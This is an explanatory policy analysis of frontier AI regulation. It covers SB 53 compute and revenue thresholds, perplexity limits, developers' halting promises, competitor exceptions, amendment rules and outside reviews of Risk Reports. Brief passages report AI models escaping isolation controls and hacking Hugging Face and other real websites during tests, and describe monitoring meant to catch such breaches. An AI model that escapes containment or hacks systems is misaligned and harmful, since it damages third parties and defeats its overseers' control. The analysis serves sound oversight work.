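Legislators have preferred numerical thresholds. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10^25 operations. According to the National Law Review, California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law covers anyone who has trained or begun training such a model, but its most demanding duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

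California added the revenue test to avoid overburdening startups, and an early amendment set it at $100 million, according to a 2025 committee analysis for the California State Assembly. Revenue is easy to check and hard to hide from an accountant. But it has little to do with danger, because a well-funded laboratory could build an extremely capable model before it sold anything.

One way a fixed compute threshold goes out of date is that more models exceed it as chips get cheaper and companies spend more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded from similar projections that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

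Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later, and less than 10^25 after about fifteen months. Raising the threshold limits the growing number of models above it but makes efficient models more likely to fall below it.

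Efficient models are already a problem for the Californian threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. The count includes reinforcement learning and other later training, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes, and many of the models used considerably less.

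An inspector with the developer's records could check a compute threshold quite easily, but the public mostly has to rely on what the developer discloses. In early 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note by Mollick quoted by the programmer Willison (2025). Kaplan writes that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high.

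### Who stays covered in California

Kaplan's statement does not exempt Anthropic from SB 53. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so a developer that has done so once still qualifies even if all its later models are smaller. Kaplan's claim also covers only "most" Claude models. One commenter replying to backslashN guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Claude Opus 5.5, used more than 10^26 operations. If any of them did, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one.

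The invented companies below show how the definitions work.

| Largest training run | Revenue last year | Status under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26, two years ago; smaller models since | $5 billion | Large frontier developer |
| 2 × 10^26, planned and under way | $800 million | Large frontier developer |
| 2 × 10^26, completed | $80 million | Frontier developer, with lighter duties |
| 9 × 10^25, completed | $5 billion | Not covered |

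The last company could have the most capable model of the four, but if it had never started a bigger training run, the law would not apply to it, however much it earned. The revenue test also works with a delay, so a company whose sales first pass $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in 2027, unless it and its affiliates had already exceeded the limit together.

A model can be exempt even when its developer is covered. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A Claude model below 10^26 training operations is not a frontier model, so Anthropic does not have to publish a report for it, even if it is more capable than an older model above the threshold. Anthropic can publish the same information voluntarily, but then the public depends on its goodwill again.

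The definition prevents a developer from staying under the threshold by counting only initial training. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that the total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model. A developer that spends 8 × 10^25 operations on initial training and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore crossed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

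The definition has other gaps. When a developer uses a large model's answers to train a smaller one, the definition does not clearly count the large model's compute towards the smaller one's total. It also leaves out the compute models use to answer questions, although Bengio and colleagues report that giving models more of it has considerably improved their results on complex problems.

### Whether to replace compute tests

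The case for keeping compute thresholds is mostly practical. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for using compute to pick out models that deserve scrutiny, while updating the thresholds and adding other measures as the technology changes. When California's Department of Technology recommends new definitions, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law) requires it to consider whether developers can know before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether others can verify the result. Compute does well on all three criteria, as long as somebody can inspect the records. Developers often discover a capability only after training, so a threshold that describes one does badly.

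The simplest change would be to lower the compute threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations. He said it would burden smaller developers and was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models. But Kaplan's figures suggest some frontier models used less than ten times the proposed limit. A revenue test can also spare most startups, so legislators could lower the compute threshold without giving every small developer the duties of a large one.

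In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes comparing developers by a different measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A lower score means better predictions. Unlike compute, perplexity falls when algorithms improve, so an efficient model can't avoid crossing the threshold just because it took little compute to train. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI has improved.

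Companies would first have to measure prediction error in the same way. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic divides text into more of them than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 1,000 units. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their average errors per token are 1.0 and about 0.71, so the second model looks much better. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would solve this, provided both companies used the same passages.

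A developer could also manipulate perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter. Auditors would notice that, but they would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler tricks. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, preferably with a reasonable third party to judge compliance.

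A more serious problem is that the measure applies to the initial stage of training. Kaplan notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that developers could turn existing base models into superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. A law that relied on perplexity could therefore miss the models that Anthropic's research threshold is meant to cover.

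Models could also reach a perplexity limit sooner than the people who set it expected. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.05 below the current log perplexity would take more than two years to reach at the old rate, but about four months at the new one.

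California would probably do better to keep its compute test and add a rule for models that fall below it. The state could require a transparency report whenever a covered developer releases a model at least as capable as its earlier frontier models, however much compute the new one used. This would take some judgement, but comparing two models from the same company is easier than deciding whether one could help build a weapon. The rule would not cover a company that had never crossed 10^26, so the state would also need a lower threshold or the power to add developers by name. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the Department of Technology must send its first recommendations to the Legislature by 1 January 2027 and further ones every year after that.

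## Choosing what must happen at the threshold, and the exceptions

Crossing a threshold changes nothing unless the policy also says what the developer must do in response. From weakest to strongest, a developer can promise to disclose the result, analyse it further, add safeguards, restrict the model's release, stop using the model internally, or stop training.

Disclosure is the least demanding requirement. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks from sabotage or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed in public, but it can keep using the model in the meantime. Further analysis takes more work, but it restrains the developer only if the developer has to wait for the result. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or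 a test by outside experts, before it recommends what to do. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would mean stopping the training if the analysis was missing.

The safeguards OpenAI must add depend on the type of danger. If a model reaches High for biology, OpenAI has to protect it against theft and, before releasing it, against misuse. High for cybersecurity also requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. For AI that speeds up AI research, High requires only security controls. OpenAI can also choose to release a model only to users it trusts.

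A rule about release does not cover a model that is still inside the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to test the models fully, and a promise to add safeguards before release would not have applied to those tests.

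Stopping internal use can be a small, routine step. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages staff when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and anyone with the logs could check whether they did.

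Stopping training costs a developer the most, but it mainly prevents the next model from becoming more dangerous. The current model's weights still exist, and staff may still be using it. A promise to halt training therefore needs to come with promises about security and internal use.

### What six developers promise

The table gives a central promise from each of six developers. Anthropic's wording dates from July 2026 and OpenAI's from April 2025. For the other four, the table uses the 2025 wording that Stelling, Murray and colleagues quote in the 2026 edition of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Later versions of these four policies may differ.

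| Developer | Promise | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", in certain competitive situations | Development and deployment |
| OpenAI | "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards | Development at Critical; mainly deployment at High |
| Google DeepMind | Protections "may include" certain measures once a model crosses a misuse threshold | Mainly deployment, with separate recommendations on security |
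| Meta | At Critical, access "strictly limited to a small number of experts", and a stop to development if mitigation fails | Development and deployment |
| xAI | "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | The system concerned, at xAI's discretion |
| Amazon | Aims to "not expose critical capabilities that have the potential to create severe risks" | Mainly deployment |

OpenAI makes the plainest promise to stop development, but it is vague about when the halt ends. The halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so specifying them is not quite enough. In April 2025, it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, it announced that Astra had reached that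 level for cybersecurity, apparently without first publishing an update.

Anthropic combines firm promises with conditional ones. It promises to keep protections against biological misuse at least as strong as its present ones, whatever its competitors do. For automated research, its promises include logging all critical AI development work and having AI search the logs for problems. It also lists far more demanding measures that it thinks the whole industry should take. Developers should be able to argue strongly that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights, and that even a company's chief executive could not get around the company's internal rules. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these measures on its own.

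### How a study scored the promise to halt

Stelling and colleagues, from the research organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The scale ran from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment, and firm wording scored higher than phrases like "may consider". One researcher first scored governance and another scored everything else, then two more checked the scores for consistency.

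One criterion covered halting development. For full marks, a developer had to promise to pause whenever it could not show that its safeguards met the required standard. It also had to explain how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable and how it would withdraw a model already in use.

| Score for halting | Developers |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |
| 25% | Amazon, G42, Magic, Microsoft, NVIDIA |
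| 10% | Google DeepMind, Naver |
| 0% | Cohere |

METR found that eight of the twelve policies had conditions for halting development, but that count looks less reassuring beside these scores. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI did not address withdrawing a released model, and that Anthropic was firmer about pausing training than about deployment. They called xAI's promise heavily hedged. xAI's score of 50% seems generous for something the company only "may" do, though the scale has no step between 25% and 50%.

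Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that copied the best provision on every criterion would have scored 54%. These totals depend little on halting, however, because the study's weights make that criterion only about 3.3% of the total (20% of 65% of a quarter). A company could delete a promise that had earned it 50% on that criterion and lose only about 1.6 points overall.

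The scores measure documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. Stelling and colleagues disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework.

Anthropic's scores are out of date. They apply to version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while the study was under way. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments, which lowered some of its scores.

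Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, but version 2 still appears to be the latest edition of the framework.

### Exceptions for what competitors do

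Anthropic's 2023 policy had a narrow exception. The company could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was probably imminent, and only if AI would help in the defence. Ordinary competition from another company would not have qualified. Anthropic would consult governments before loosening the restrictions and make its case publicly as far as possible.

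In October 2024 Anthropic adopted a broader clause, which allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. In the May 2025 edition, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate, but not to consult a government beforehand or to remain safer than the other developer.

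OpenAI wrote a stricter version in April 2025. The company may adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has produced or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

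But OpenAI can take competitors into account without using this clause. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments when deciding whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. If a competitor's release raises that baseline, the group could find weaker safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI would not clearly have to announce that it had made an exception.

Other developers put the comparison into the threshold itself. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Once a competitor has released a model that enables the same attack, Meta's model is no longer unique, so Meta may never have to invoke an exception. Google DeepMind compares its models' abilities with those of "widely available" models, and version 3.0 of its framework lets it justify deployment on the grounds that a model adds little risk relative to competitors.

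Under its earlier policies, Anthropic had to hold back unless an exception applied. Now it has to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors. Appendix A of its current policy contains three commitments, two of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

- **Anthropic in the lead.** If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must be able to argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
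- **Competitors with strong safety measures.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it must match or exceed their overall protection. It will delay as needed until it does.
- **A better safeguard elsewhere.** If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match its performance. It does not have to delay.

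Neither duty to delay applies when even one careless competitor is close behind, which is when the temptation to hurry is greatest. If Anthropic has four close competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of having strong safety measures, the chance that all four have them is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Anthropic would still need strong evidence that they all do.

Outside these situations, Anthropic has said since April 2026 that it would "strongly consider pausing". If a major reason for going ahead is that its models add relatively little to the risk from everyone else's, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic also judges the industry-wide risk to be high, the report must compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

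### One scenario under each clause

Suppose a developer's new model has crossed the relevant threshold, and the required safeguards will take four months to build. A competitor plans to release a similar model in six weeks. A leaked memo suggests that the competitor's safeguards will be weaker, but nobody outside that company can confirm this.

| Clause | What the developer must do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
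| Anthropic, 2023 | Wait four months | Commercial competition is not an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation, but it need not wait if it decides to lower its safeguards | It can judge for itself that the competitor is about to pose a serious risk |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Wait at least six weeks | A leak does not rigorously confirm anything |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Consider pausing, but it need not wait | It has no clear lead and no strong evidence that the competitor is safe |

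If the competitor then launches and tests show that its safeguards are weak, a developer with OpenAI's clause could loosen its own safeguards if it met the clause's other conditions. If the competitor were clearly a year behind, a developer under Anthropic's current policy would have to wait the four months.

Suppose the memo was wrong and the competitor's safeguards are excellent. Under the 2024 clause, the developer might already have released its model because of a false report. Under the 2026 policy, it could do the same because it lacked evidence that the competitor was careful. When the developer is unsure about a competitor, OpenAI's clause keeps its safeguards in place, whereas Anthropic's current policy does not require it to delay.

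### Should a promise depend on competitors?

When Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026, it argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the field's pace and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

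The total risk does depend on what every developer does, and OpenAI thinks that slowing the frontier to a safe pace will take collective action by the leading developers and government measures to change their incentives and monitor them. But how much ground a developer loses by pausing depends on how long the pause lasts and how far ahead the developer is. A four-month pause would leave a developer with a nine-month lead still five months ahead, but would put one with a two-month lead two months behind. A developer loses less ground if it delays only the release and continues its research. It may also lose little in a short halt. OpenAI, for example, paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026 without making the pause conditional on what its competitors did.

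The argument also applies to some responses better than others. A careless competitor is no reason to disclose less or to protect model weights less well, since a theft could put that competitor ahead. Exceptions for competition should therefore cover delays and perhaps some restrictions on use, but not security or reporting.

The main objection is that conditions about competitors are hard to verify. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its scenarios apply. A competitor may not have released its best model, and it has reasons to exaggerate its progress and its precautions. The developer weighing this evidence also wants to launch its own product, and among several competitors it can usually find one that seems close behind and less careful.

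A vague exception also makes a promise easier to abandon, because a company can invoke the exception and say it is following its policy, rather than openly revise the policy and have to defend the change.

Stelling and colleagues point out that if developers measure themselves against each other, one company's lower standards can lower everyone's. Suppose three companies' protections rate 10, 8 and 3 on some scale. If the first two need only stay more protective than the third, both could fall to 4. The least careful company would then set the standard, much as Anthropic feared. OpenAI's condition about overall risk ought to prevent this, though OpenAI makes that assessment itself. The fall to 4 could raise overall risk because attackers who could not get what they wanted from the weakest model might now get it from the other two.

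On balance, a narrow exception is better than either a broad one or none. With no exception, a developer has to keep waiting even when waiting no longer protects anyone, and it will probably rewrite the promise under that pressure. But a good exception doesn't guarantee that the promise survives. Anthropic still had its 2024 clause when it removed the pause commitment. The situation it feared had not arisen, so it probably could not have invoked the clause, and it changed the rule instead.

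### Writing an exception that outsiders can check

Outsiders can check an exception if the policy names the evidence and the decision-maker, requires public notice, and sets an end date.

"Strong evidence" is too loose a standard because the developer decides what is strong. The policy could instead require that an outside tester, such as a government institute, has bypassed the safeguards on the competitor's released model and got it to complete a specified dangerous task. Rumours about unreleased models would not count unless a government body with access to those models confirmed them. The developer would sometimes lose several weeks waiting for proof.

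The managers who want to launch should not be the ones who decide. OpenAI's executives make the final decision on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, although a board committee oversees them. Anthropic requires approval from the board and the Trust, which is better, but only when the comparison with competitors plays "a major role", and someone has to decide whether it does. A policy could require a board vote whenever the company relaxes a safeguard because of a competitor's conduct.

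OpenAI promises to acknowledge an adjustment publicly but sets no deadline. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so the public could learn of a decision long after it took effect unless Anthropic releases a separate analysis sooner. A developer should give notice before it acts, and should identify the competitor, the evidence and the safeguard that will change. It can withhold details that would help an attacker, as long as it announces that it is using the exception.

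None of the four clauses sets an end date for lowered safeguards. An exception could lapse after 90 days unless the board renews it on new evidence. If the model is on the developer's own servers, the developer can then restore the safeguards or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall published weights, so the exception should not allow a developer to publish them.

In the scenario above, a developer with such a clause would wait six weeks for the competitor's launch. Suppose testers then took a week to defeat the competitor's safeguards, and the board took another week to vote and publish its notice. The developer could then release its model on its own servers in week 8 instead of week 17. The exception would lapse around week 21, a month after the full safeguards should have been ready.

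## Recording changes and letting outsiders check

A developer that finds an exception in its safety policy too narrow can rewrite it. How firmly the policy binds the developer therefore depends on the rules for amending it, including who approves a change and when the public finds out.

Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before it approves a change to the RSP, but the Trust cannot veto the change. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log.

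Publishing on the effective date satisfies this rule but gives outsiders no time to object. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic announced version 3.0, which dropped the pause commitment and took effect the same day. The May 2025 edition had a slightly stricter rule, in which Anthropic promised to update the public version before any change took effect. By April 2026 the wording was "prior to or on its effective date". Outsiders lost little, since Anthropic could have met the old wording by publishing a few minutes early. But Anthropic can evidently loosen its rule for amendments in the same way as any other.

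The table compares Anthropic's rules with those for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (which covers the company's legal duties), and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Policy | Who proposes a change | Who decides | When the public learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, after consulting the Trust | On or before the effective date, with a change log |
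| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No rule, but the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposals | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | No deadline |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Safety Advisory Group, executives and several named officers | No named approver; two boards see material changes "for oversight" | Change log with reasons within 30 days after a material change |
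| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | No rule | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version | No deadline |

On paper, OpenAI's chief executive has the most freedom. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without it, so the main check on an amendment is that the board may reverse it afterwards. For the Frontier Governance Framework, the legal department decides which updates are necessary, and OpenAI has to explain only the material ones. If OpenAI weakened a safeguard, the public might not learn why for 30 days.

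Google DeepMind lists its versions with their dates and summarises the changes in version 3.1, but not those in versions 2.0 and 3.0. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a GovAI researcher, notes that the company published the April 2026 version without a press release, unlike the earlier ones. The researcher thought the new version was better overall but found its governance section thin because it leaves out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree.

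### Giving outsiders time to object

With a notice period, a company would publish a draft with the changes marked, explain its reasons, and wait, say, 60 days before the new text took effect. Employees, customers and legislators could respond while the old rule still applied.

A 60-day wait before changes take effect should apply only when a company loosens a commitment. Applying it to every change would be impractical. Anthropic published versions 3.1 to 3.4 of its policy between April and July 2026, about four to six weeks apart. With a 60-day wait, version 3.1 would have taken effect on 1 June, six days after Anthropic published version 3.3. Some of the changes also made the policy stricter, and delaying those would have had no benefit.

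Someone then has to decide what counts as loosening. The executives who propose a change have a reason to call it a clarification, so the Trust or an outside reviewer would be a better judge. When a revision loosens some clauses and tightens others, the company could adopt the stricter clauses immediately and delay the rest.

A supermajority rule makes loosening a commitment harder by requiring more votes. On a board of seven, four directors can pass a change by simple majority, but a two-thirds rule requires five, so three objectors could block it. This helps only if at least three directors are independent enough to object.

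Requiring the Trust's consent would probably be a stronger check than consulting it. Anthropic already requires the Trust's consent for smaller decisions, such as the choice of external reviewers. But the Trust can't veto amendments to the RSP, so the board could consult it and then remove its power over reviewers.

A company might also change a rule to suit a particular model. To prevent this, it could apply a looser threshold only to models whose training starts after the change is announced. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi (2026) wants a much higher bar for changing rules, especially in response to a pending event. Zvi expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. But Zvi accepts that developers must sometimes be able to relax rules, since otherwise they could never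 write strict ones.

### How to audit a revision

Notice of a change is useful only if people can work out what changed, which requires complete copies of the old and new texts. Anthropic links to every earlier version of the RSP from its updates page. Independent copies are safer, since a company can take down its own. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds the framework that OpenAI replaced in 2025 and Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024.

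The auditor then compares the texts. This is hardest for version 3.0, Anthropic's biggest revision, because the company's updates page lists no marked-up comparison, or redline, for it. Anthropic has published redlines with most of its smaller revisions. In the change log, it calls version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to its announcement for a summary.

A redline of a complete rewrite doesn't help much, since software marks almost every line as changed. The auditor should list each commitment in the old text and search for it in the new one, because someone who starts from the new text can easily overlook a promise that is no longer there. It's best to read the company's summary of the changes last and check it against the list.

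The auditor can then label each old commitment as kept, weakened, moved or removed. All but one of the examples below compare the governance rules in Anthropic's May 2025 and July 2026 RSPs. The other comes from OpenAI's 2025 revision.

| Label | Commitment | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Anthropic's limits on non-disparagement agreements | The wording is the same |
| Weakened | Publishing information about internal reports of violations | Anthropic promised to do so periodically; now it "may" give public notice of confirmed cases with a material safety risk |
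| Moved to another document | OpenAI's rules on AI that persuades people | OpenAI now handles these risks outside the Preparedness Framework, partly through its usage policies |
| Removed | Running exercises for incidents such as a pause in training | Anthropic may still run them, but the RSP no longer requires it to |

A commitment can lose force when a company moves it to another document, even if it is still easy to find. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, for example, lists public goals that the company says are not hard commitments. If Anthropic moved a promise from the RSP to the roadmap and then failed to keep it, the company would have to report the failure but would not have broken its policy.

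### A worked example from July 2026

Version 3.4 of the RSP changed who inside Anthropic can read an unredacted Risk Report. In April, Anthropic promised to share final, unredacted reports with its regular-clearance staff, who have its ordinary level of internal access. Since July, it has had to share unredacted reports with at least 200 employees and a version with minimal redactions with all regular-clearance staff.

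| Commitment | April 2026 | July 2026 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report for staff | All regular-clearance staff | At least 200 employees | Weakened |
| Minimally redacted report for staff | Unnecessary, as they saw the full report | All regular-clearance staff | New, a partial replacement |
| Telling the public about redactions | No requirement | Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists | Strengthened |
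| Date up to which the report covers Anthropic's models | Publication | Up to 30 days before publication | Weakened |
| Staff who have read the full report can object to its redactions | "a large number of employees" | The same words | Kept, but probably with fewer readers |

Anthropic recorded the changes in its log and explained that some information is both important to the risk assessment and so sensitive that fewer people should have it, especially as the company grows. This is a reasonable concern, since a secret becomes harder to keep as more people learn it. But a fixed minimum also lets a growing company show the full report to a shrinking share of its staff. For example, 200 readers would be 20% of the people with regular clearance if there were 1,000 of them, but 5% if there were 4,000.

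An auditor who looked only at the altered sentences would miss the effect in the last row, because the wording there didn't change. Anthropic must sometimes commission an outside review if the public report leaves out important information, and it expects employees who have read the full report to point out such omissions. If fewer people read the full report, it's less likely that one of them will object.

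The result also depends on which earlier version the auditor chooses for comparison. In May 2025, Anthropic promised regular-clearance staff only summaries of its main safety assessments, and showed minimally redacted versions to a subset of employees. The July 2026 rule is less open than the April rule but more open than the May 2025 one.

### What Risk Reports can reveal

A developer can also change its practices without changing its policy. Anthropic discloses such changes mainly through its Risk Reports. Each report must cover the threats Anthropic considered, its test results and safeguards, the remaining risk, and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

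If Anthropic has described a safeguard in an earlier report, it must either keep the safeguard as described or report any noteworthy departure, usually in the next report. This is the most useful requirement for catching a quiet reversal. Anthropic must also review its past decisions to use new models internally and admit which roadmap goals it missed.

The second report came out on 14 August 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed, and its rating for known chemical and biological weapons got worse as a result. Zvi, who had been sceptical of these reports, now thought Anthropic was revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose.

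A company can only report what it notices. Zvi points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three of those cases. Anthropic discovered this only during a large review that followed events at OpenAI.

The reports can also be slow. The August report covered Anthropic's models and actions up to 15 July, so it used the full 30 days that the July amendment allows. If Anthropic had weakened a safeguard on 16 July, the public might not have learned of it until February 2027, unless Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily or had to publish a separate analysis of a new model.

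Anthropic can redact reports for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, and says other reasons may apply. It must disclose each redaction and aims to justify it briefly. Readers of the public version can see that something is missing, but they can't tell whether it would have changed their minds. Somebody outside the company has to read the full report to judge that.

### When Anthropic must get an outside review

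Whether Anthropic must get an external review depends on which models a Risk Report covers and how much the public version omits. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can decide that the omissions are important enough to keep readers from properly assessing the conclusions.

| Models covered | Public version has minor redactions | Public version omits important information |
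|---|---|---|
| None above the research threshold | No review required | No review required |
| At least one above the research threshold | No review required | Review required |

Since 29 April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, regardless of the models' capabilities. The review can be private, in which case outsiders may never see the findings. The same amendment gave the Trust the power to approve reviewers. Previously, Anthropic only had to consult it. According to Zvi, the Trust did not request a review of the August report. Zvi thinks it should request one next time.

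Anthropic's November 2026 announcement about the research threshold relied on expectations, so it left open whether any existing model counts as having crossed the threshold. It is therefore also unclear whether a heavily redacted report on today's models would need a review.

Reviewers must have relevant expertise, reasons to be candid and no financial interest in Anthropic. Someone married to an Anthropic employee, for example, could not conduct a review. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They assess the report's argument and evidence, whether its redactions are reasonable, and whether the missing information matters to any of their disagreements with the report. They must keep confidential information secret, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

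These reviews usually come too late to prevent a decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make their decisions before passing the report to the board and the Trust. Reviewers receive the report within a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so their findings could reach the board 37 days after the report. Anthropic says it will try to complete the review before the board sees the report, and may eventually require this.

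About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside reviewer to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer might find that a report was late, but would not judge whether the report's conclusions were right.

### METR's review of the February 2026 report

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's first Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

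Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its model. METR thought the results provided little evidence because the sample was too small, the possible answers were too coarse, and the framing was poor. In earlier research, METR had also found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also mistakenly counted one missing answer as a negative one, which would change the result of a 20-person survey by five percentage points.

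METR also thought the argument had a gap, because a survey that found no full automation of AI research would not rule out AI speeding up that research substantially, which could be dangerous too.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low, because by May it had other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. A weak argument matters even when its conclusion is right, because a developer could reuse it for a more capable model, where the conclusion might be wrong.

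After Anthropic planned changes to its Risk Report, METR wrote a second review that took them into account. The updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had the same verdict, so the planned changes had not resolved METR's main objection. METR recommended reading the original review, which assessed the report as METR first received it. In March, METR (2026) had also published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Keeping both reviews public makes it harder for a company to fix a report quietly and then claim the criticism was mistaken.

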